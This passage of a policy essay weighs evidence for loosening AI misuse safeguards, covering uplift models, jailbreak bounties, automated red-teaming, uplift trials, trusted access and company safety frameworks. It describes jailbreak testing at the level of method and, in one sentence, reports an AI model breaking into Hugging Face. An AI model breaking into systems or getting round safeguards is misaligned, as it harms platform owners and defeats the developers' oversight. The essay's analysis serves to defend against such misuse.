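3. The developer adds time for obstacles that it tests separately. Testers keep their accounts, for example, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time that another team needed to get round the identity checks.
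4. An uplift model turns the testers' times into an estimate of expected harm.

In simplified form, the uplift model is:

expected harm = *a* × *D* × average chance of success

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from one success. Safeguards lower the average chance of success by using up attackers' time. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards they need *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get *r* answers past the safeguards. They reach the same chance of success later, and some people will have given up by then.

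Suppose a novice with an unguarded model needs 60 days and 120 requests for a 1% chance of success, and has no chance if they stop sooner. If each answer takes half a day to extract, the present safeguards add 60 days. A weaker version might add only 12. With invented figures for how many people would persist, 20 attempts a year give these results:

| Safeguards | Days needed | Share of attackers who last that long | Expected successes per year |
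|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Weaker version | 72 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Present version | 120 | 10% | 0.02 |

The number of attempts is the same in every row because Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number each year. They use the same *a* whether the assistant has safeguards, has none or doesn't exist. Their model therefore accounts for people who start and give up, but not for people who would start only because the safeguards had become weaker. In the example, weakening the safeguards multiplies the expected successes by four. If it also raised the number of attempts from 20 to 100, the expected successes would be multiplied by twenty.

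They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For *a*, this means choosing a number large enough to include the people whom weaker safeguards might attract. The developer can also calculate how many attempts each version could withstand. If the limit is 0.1 successes a year, the present version stays within it for up to 100 attempts and the weaker version for only 25. A developer that expects 20 attempts but can't rule out 30 should therefore keep the present version.

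The safety case also rests on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is available. Part of the evidence is that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. The developer can remove them, but if it decides to weaken them, it needs a new safety case.

The imaginary developer also keeps testing after release, and promises to correct any problem within a month of seeing that the risk is on course to cross the threshold, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they ran a simulation to see whether it could be short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes about three months to cross the threshold because attackers' projects are slow. This assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try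 to cause harm or when they start. If news of the jailbreak attracted many new attackers, the developer could have less time. Clymer and colleagues leave the problem open for harms that take only days.

### Attacking the weaker version first

A developer can measure how hard a weaker safeguard is to beat by building it and paying people to attack it before releasing it. Paid testers have no reason to stay away, so the result doesn't depend on deterrence. Anthropic already does something similar. According to its February 2026 risk report, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers.

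Results from the old version are a poor substitute for testing the new one, because a less strict classifier may be easier to beat. Replaying old attacks on the new version is an easy check. In May 2025 Anthropic took attacks that had made an early version of its system give at least half the detail an unguarded model would, and tried them on two later versions. The version that had withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1% of them, and the candidate for release blocked 98.3%. A poor score on such a test is a good reason to abandon a change, but a good score is weaker evidence for making it, because the attacks were designed to beat a different system and real attackers will look for new methods.

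Automation has made collecting new attacks much faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with human bug bounties held between April and September 2026. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of Anthropic's biological classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

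At that speed, a developer could test five or six classifier settings in two weeks and see how quickly resistance falls as the filter gets looser. One setting may let through far more harmless requests with almost no loss of robustness, while the next is much easier to break. The comparison covered only eight questions, though, and an attacker may need answers to others. Attackers may also build similar tools, in which case the developer should judge a weaker version by the attack that takes the least effort, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

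The test is useful only if testers have some success. If they spend 1,000 hours on each of two versions and find no universal jailbreak in either, the developer has the same upper bound for both and can't tell which is stronger. The progress curves that Clymer and colleagues recommend can still show a difference, because testers may get three answers in a week from one version and six from the other even if nobody gets all of them.

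Test results also depend on the testers' incentives. Clymer and colleagues would pay testers large bonuses for getting past the safeguards and make sure they hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. They would also give testers whatever a real novice could use, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets.

These tests are least useful for a change in penalties. In the safety case, a ban delays an attacker by the time needed to open a new account, and a developer that replaced bans with warnings would subtract that time. But some people may stay away because they fear the company will report them to the police, and paid testers don't have that fear.

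### How much help the model gives

If a model without safeguards gives attackers no real help, it doesn't matter how many people get past the safeguards, just as it wouldn't matter how many people broke into Fort Knox if the vault were empty. Uplift trials test whether a model helps by giving one group the model without safeguards and comparing their performance with that of a group that has only the internet.

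An uplift trial can justify a weaker safeguard in a way that an absence of observed jailbreaks can't. In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group (63% against 25%), though every plan had critical failures. That was a little below 2.8, Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied them anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Claude Sonnet 4 gave less help, and Anthropic let it run with lighter safeguards based on this and other tests.

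The trials are small, however. Each group has 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte grades their plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic also didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the February report. It saves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for lighter safeguards, and applies stricter safeguards to its strongest models without a trial.

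A plan's score is also different from its chance of working. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote complete laboratory protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Assistance | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
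| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 12 | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. But a protocol with four critical failures fails, as does one with seven, so the chance of success could stay near zero while scores improve, then rise quickly once the last few errors are fixed. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the same model to plan a catastrophic attack, and the graders judged that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

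Laboratory work is harder to test than planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

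This surprised many experts and is some of the best evidence that the models of mid-2025 were less dangerous than their test scores suggested. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people in either group finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A developer that used this trial to justify switching off its classifiers would have to accept that the models might more than double a novice's chance of success.

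The result is also going out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, so lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

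It is hard to run trials on this scale often enough to keep up with new models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and contributed to the laboratory trial, the project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

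A trial can also measure how useful a model remains after a jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The first group had only the internet, the second had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a working jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

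With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks damage a model's answers so badly. The result also gives little support for loosening a classifier, because someone whose request gets through a looser filter doesn't need a jailbreak and gets the model's full ability.

### Loosening a little and watching

A developer eventually has to give real users the weaker safeguard to learn how many more people would attempt misuse. It can limit the danger by weakening the safeguard for a random tenth of accounts for a month, and by agreeing beforehand on a rule for stopping early. Comparing these accounts with the rest keeps the developer from mistaking an outside event, such as a wave of fraud, for an effect of the change.

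This works well for common misuse. Suppose the developer normally finds ten cases of fraud a week among the accounts in the trial, or 40 in four weeks. By chance, the four-week total would usually fall between about 28 and 52. If the looser safeguard doubled the fraud, the developer would expect 80 cases, and the chance of seeing more than 52 would be over 99%. One week of data would often be enough to raise suspicion.

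For a very rare event, the same trial is almost useless, even if the developer loosens the safeguard for everyone:

| | Fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 10 a week | One every 30 years |
| Rate after doubling | 20 a week | One every 15 years |
| Expected in four weeks at the normal rate | 40 | 0.0026 |
| Expected in four weeks after doubling | 80 | 0.0051 |
| Chance of no cases in four weeks, normal rate | Almost zero | 99.7% |
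| Chance of no cases in four weeks, doubled rate | Almost zero | 99.5% |

An observer might start out thinking that the risk of an attack was equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same. After four weeks without an attack, they would still put the chance of a doubling at 49.9%. It would take about 88 years without an attack to bring that down to 5%. An attack during that time would be more informative, but the purpose of the trial was to avoid one.

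Even for common misuse, a small trial can underestimate how many new people would try. In the earlier example of 1,000 potential attackers, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 5% for everyone led 784 more people to try. If only a tenth of accounts had the looser safeguard and attackers couldn't tell which, their average chance of success would be about 0.6%, and none of those 784 would find it worth trying. If attackers can tell which accounts are looser, they may all use those, and the trial will overestimate the increase instead.

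Keeping the trial secret creates a similar problem, because the results leave out people who would come only after a public announcement. Such people were also missing during the eleven-month gap that The Next Web reported on. If a developer plans to announce the change eventually, it should therefore also announce it during the trial, at least for types of misuse it can tolerate more of.

The developer also has to count misuse attempts the same way before and after the change. If it loosens a classifier and then counts blocked requests, the number may fall even though more people are attempting misuse, because the classifier now lets some of their requests through. The developer can avoid this by running the old classifier in the background, without blocking anything, and recording what it would have blocked.

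Those records may also be the best available evidence about rare misuse, since serious requests for help with weapons are more common than attacks. If such requests doubled during a trial, the developer would have a good reason to stop. The absence of such a rise would be only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers may disguise their requests and the number of requests per attack may change under weaker safeguards.

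### Harm that cannot be undone

A developer can restore a filter within hours, but it can't take back the answers its model has already given. METR recognises this limit in its proposal. Relying on a trial every six months may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely, but not if the release is irreversible or the stakes between trials are too high. A one-month trial could also end long before a weapons project caused visible harm.

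Anthropic gives a similar reason for relying on prevention against the most extreme biological weapons. Rare catastrophes come with few early warnings, so a developer can't learn from small failures.

The greater the possible harm, the smaller the increase in risk a developer has to rule out. Anthropic cites estimates of the cost of Covid-19 that range from about $8.5 trillion in lost output worldwide over two years to about $16 trillion for the United States alone, including the value of lives and health. Suppose a biological attack would cause $10 trillion of damage, and loosening a biology filter would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 1 in 10,000. No trial on real users could detect an increase that small, so the developer would have to rely on attacks by testers, uplift trials and a deliberately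 high estimate of the number of attempts.

For fraud that costs $10,000 a case, the same benefit would outweigh up to 100,000 additional cases a year. A developer could count the additional cases and reverse the change if there were too many. The developer can therefore reasonably try the looser safeguard first and judge it by the results, as long as it also considers who bears the losses.

### Who has to prove what

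People who want looser safeguards can object that nobody will ever prove a model safe. If developers must prove safety before loosening a safeguard, every safeguard will become permanent, however little it achieves. The objection is stronger because developers sometimes add safeguards on weak evidence. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger, though it hadn't shown that the danger was real. Safeguards will accumulate if developers can add them when uncertain but must be certain before removing them.

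Some safety researchers share part of this concern. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. METR argues for spending less time proving that current models are safe and more time learning to recognise when future models are dangerous.

However, the evidence for a change doesn't have to amount to proof. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to show that expected harm is below a threshold. Anthropic recommends that the industry require a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers have met such standards, as Anthropic did when it gave Sonnet 4 lighter safeguards.

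Safeguards can also become less necessary. Clymer and colleagues mention measures that make society more resilient, such as using AI to find and fix flaws in important software, which would make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging. Some safeguards are temporary from the start. Anthropic used Fable 5's original biology filter so that it wouldn't have to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter.

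The objection is more persuasive for the strongest models in biology. Uplift trials are the most direct way to show that a safeguard is unnecessary, but they can't show this once a model does provide uplift, which each new model is more likely to do. The developer can still make its filter more precise or give vetted scientists more access. But it may have no acceptable way to show that removing the filter for the general public would be safe, so the filter might have to stay for many years. That would hinder people with legitimate uses, and a developer should measure this burden as carefully as it measures jailbreaks.

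Developers can help keep safeguards from becoming permanent by default by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to remove them. METR recommends that companies think ahead about which trial results should trigger new safeguards, and companies could do the same for removing existing ones. A developer might commit to repeating the tests every six months. It would loosen a filter if testers found the weaker version almost as hard to beat and the expected harm stayed below the threshold even with ten times the estimated number of attempts. Critics could then dispute the choice of ten, and the developer would find it harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

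## On what grounds have safeguards been loosened?

AI companies have loosened safeguards several times, but rarely on the basis of a clean record alone. OpenAI cited one in 2019 when it released the full version of its language model GPT-2, though it also had test results and months of experience with smaller versions. More recently, companies have justified loosening safeguards by saying they had fixed a problem, made a filter more accurate or checked who the users were. Under their written policies, they could also loosen safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones.

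### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. GPT-2 had no refusal training or classifiers, so withholding the model was the main safeguard. OpenAI lifted this safeguard in stages, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

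When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI knew of no actual cases. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

For eleven weeks, anyone had been able to download a version half the size of the full model and use it however they liked. Without such access, the record would have been almost worthless. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. A propagandist would have gained little by waiting for the full model, so the lack of known misuse of the smaller one was a reasonable guide, though it covered only a short period. Staged release can answer part of the Fort Knox argument in this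 way, provided that each stage is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

OpenAI's other evidence was mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on by itself. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a replica of the full model that cost about $50,000 to train, so withholding the model no longer gave much protection.

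The release of GPT-2 does not seem to have caused serious harm. This may be because few people wanted to misuse it, or because its writing was too poor to make misuse worthwhile. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable, so the good outcome is weak evidence that later models would be safe to release. OpenAI also could not have taken GPT-2 back if it had proved harmful.

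### ChatGPT and mental health

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said ChatGPT would get a more human personality within weeks, for users who wanted one, and that verified adults could generate erotica from December.

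Altman's post gave no figures, but OpenAI published some about two weeks later. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the latest version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

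This is much better evidence than a few months without observed jailbreaks, because it shows that unwanted responses to the hardest conversations fell from 23% to 9%. But OpenAI tested the model it had just made safer, not the model with looser safeguards that the decision was about.

Deterrence hardly matters in this case, because someone in a crisis is not weighing the odds of getting past a safeguard, but the blocking effect still matters. If ChatGPT was doing less harm because it was restrictive with everyone, relaxing it would bring the harm back. OpenAI could safely relax it for everyone else if ChatGPT had become better at recognising people in distress. Altman did not distinguish between these explanations in his post. OpenAI could have done so by running the relaxed version through the same test conversations and publishing the result.

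OpenAI released a warmer model in November but delayed the launch of erotica to improve its estimates of users' ages first. It also faced lawsuits over earlier versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July review of nine AI companies, cites the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. Raine's family alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards over time. The alleged changes came before Altman's announcement, so the case is not evidence about the effects of the October decision.

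### A more precise biology filter

Anthropic did not cite a clean record when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. That was sensible, because the original classifier had blocked almost every biology question in the two months since launch, so a record from that period could not have shown which questions were safe to allow.

Anthropic argued that the new classifier was better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. It had written detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. Patients could now get help understanding lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

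"Generally" is a vague word for the most important result. Anthropic reported that handovers to a weaker model fell by about 85%, but it did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers missed, or how long the new one withstood attack. It may well have had such figures, because it usually runs a bug bounty before a significant change to its classifiers.

Even the meaning of the 85% figure is a little unclear. In August Anthropic described it as the reduction in biology-related handovers overall, and in September as the reduction in handovers for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly right if nearly all the handovers had been for harmless questions, but neither shows what happened to handovers for dangerous questions.

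Anthropic carried the new biology safeguards over to Fable 5.1 in September. Because a weapons project would take months, the period since August is too short to show whether the change was safe.

### What overblocking costs

The first argument for loosening safeguards is that they prevent useful work. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Fable 5's launch in June "was swiftly greeted with a backlash" from AI researchers once it emerged that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. Anthropic had expected the frustration and accepted it in order to release the model sooner.

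Part of the downside of safeguards can be measured, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the difference may be chance, but much of it probably comes from tasks that Fable's safeguards passed to a weaker model.

The loss may be larger in drug development, which often starts with a search for molecules that bind tightly to a target in the body. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins for 12 such targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. A team that needed ten working proteins would need to make about 20 designs instead of 70 to 100. Fable sends professional work of this kind to a weaker model, and for now Anthropic limits most researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

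Security work has a similar problem. Defenders sometimes need an exploit to convince a manager that a flaw is urgent, but Fable 5.1 hands off requests to write one instead of answering them. It does the same with requests for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. A hospital's security team will probably accept the refusal, while a criminal can look for a jailbreak or another model.

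These drawbacks are a good reason to look for a safer way to loosen a filter. They don't indicate how many people would misuse the model afterwards, so a developer still has to estimate that separately.

### Trusted access

Companies can avoid many of these drawbacks by loosening safeguards only for people they have checked. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological and chemical classifiers. A few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to offer models without the classifiers, on isolated government networks, to any number of authorised people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance.

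Anthropic has since set up the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and the Cyber Verification Program for security workers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both now offer access to the newest Mythos model. The life sciences programme began in partnership with the US government, and when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it.

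Trusted access loosens a model's safeguards only for users who pass checks. Suppose 10,000 honest biologists and ten attackers want to use a model without its biology filter, and the checks admit 95% of the biologists and 10% of the attackers. The unfiltered model would then serve 9,500 biologists and one attacker. Removing the filter for everyone would help only 500 more biologists, but it would also help nine more attackers and anyone else the news attracted. Under trusted access, the one attacker who passed the checks would also know that the company had their name.

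The case for this kind of loosening depends on how good the checks are, which can't be judged from a clean record among ordinary users. Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would get approval or steal a trusted customer's access key, and it expects this danger to need more attention as it grants more exemptions. In November 2025 it began to exempt only the employees who needed it at large organisations, instead of the whole organisation, which leaves fewer exempt keys for an attacker to steal.

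Checking people once may not be enough, because identity checks alone cannot catch a legitimate user who gradually turns to misuse. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting banks' rules against money laundering to biological AI tools, combining identity checks with screening of the model's answers and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. The identity checks are still useful because monitoring alone may catch the misuse without showing who is responsible.

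Such checks burden honest users, most heavily those with the least support. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A student, an independent scientist or a volunteer who maintains widely used security software may have no institution to apply through. But the people in Anthropic's five worrying biological cases were all working scientists, so some of them might have had better credentials than the volunteer.

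### Less offline monitoring

Anthropic had a different reason for reducing its offline monitoring, which was that it had not found the monitoring actionable enough. A team that rarely learns anything it can act on from such monitoring may do more good by running a larger bug bounty.

But offline monitoring could also measure how often people used jailbreaks in practice, even if no individual finding led to action. If a developer halves the share of successful jailbreaks it would notice, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate that is twice as high for the same record of none observed, even though the classifiers are as strong as before.

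Anthropic still has its bounty and outside investigators, so it may not have lost much information through the change. However, offline monitoring could show what ordinary users were doing, while a bounty shows only what people can do when paid to try.

### What company policies allow

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a fairly clear rule against weakening some safeguards. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first generation. The company can change the details, but it must report noteworthy changes and try hard to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase the risk.

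Under this rule, Anthropic can make a classifier more accurate but should not make it easier to beat, even if few or no jailbreaks have been observed. The main measures it promises to maintain include classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and outside investigators, but offline monitoring is not listed. Using the first classifiers as a minimum is also a problem because attackers now have automated tools that they lacked in 2025, so a classifier only as robust as the first generation would give less protection today.

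Anthropic judges its own compliance in most respects. The chief executive and another senior official approve its risk reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but doesn't judge the outcome. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

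Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026, it also revised the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the safety goals in the company's new public roadmap are not hard commitments either, although Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

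Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not happened yet. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are risky anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

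The policy does include some promises to delay. For models capable of automating AI research, Anthropic will delay as needed if it is clearly in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to loosen its safeguards. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

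OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But in April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

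Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. The public announcement condition is valuable because outsiders could at least see the decision and dispute it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because several developers could each meet it in turn and together remove most of the protection. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). This came after it concluded that a forthcoming model might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and after another of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

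In its July review, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. One of the seven reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also worried that every developer could now cite its competitors' lack of strict rules to excuse its own.

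The texts of the policies support the finding that the pledges became weaker, though Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The finding is about promises, and a company can drop a promise to pause while keeping all its filters. The promise matters most if the filters turn out to be inadequate, because it commits the company to stopping instead of continuing with them.

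### Fewer mistakes or less protection

A large fall in blocked requests can come from a better filter or a weaker one. Suppose a model receives 100,000 harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. Its developer could cut the number of blocked requests by about 85% in either of two ways:

| | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions blocked | Dangerous questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
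| Original filter | 20,000 | 98 | 2 |
| Retrained filter, more accurate | 3,000 | 98 | 2 |
| Original filter, higher threshold for blocking | 3,000 | 80 | 20 |

Ordinary users would notice no difference between the last two filters. With the retrained filter, an attacker is as likely to get an answer as before, so the developer has little reason to expect more attempts. With the higher threshold, ten times as many dangerous questions get through even if the number of attempts stays the same, and the better odds may attract more attackers. The Fort Knox argument therefore applies mainly to the higher threshold.

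Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and if its checks were good, it never needed an absence of jailbreaks to justify the change. OpenAI described its ChatGPT decision similarly, as lifting restrictions from people who had not needed them, but it published less evidence that the relaxed model could identify those people. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 removed a safeguard altogether, so the Fort Knox argument applied in full. Experience with the smaller versions was a large part of the answer to that argument.

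A retrained filter can still be weaker in ways this table would not show. It might block 98 of 100 dangerous questions when people ask them plainly but fail sooner against someone who spends a week trying to disguise one. A developer who claims only to have reduced a filter's mistakes therefore needs to show that the new version misses no more dangerous requests and is no easier for skilled attackers to beat.
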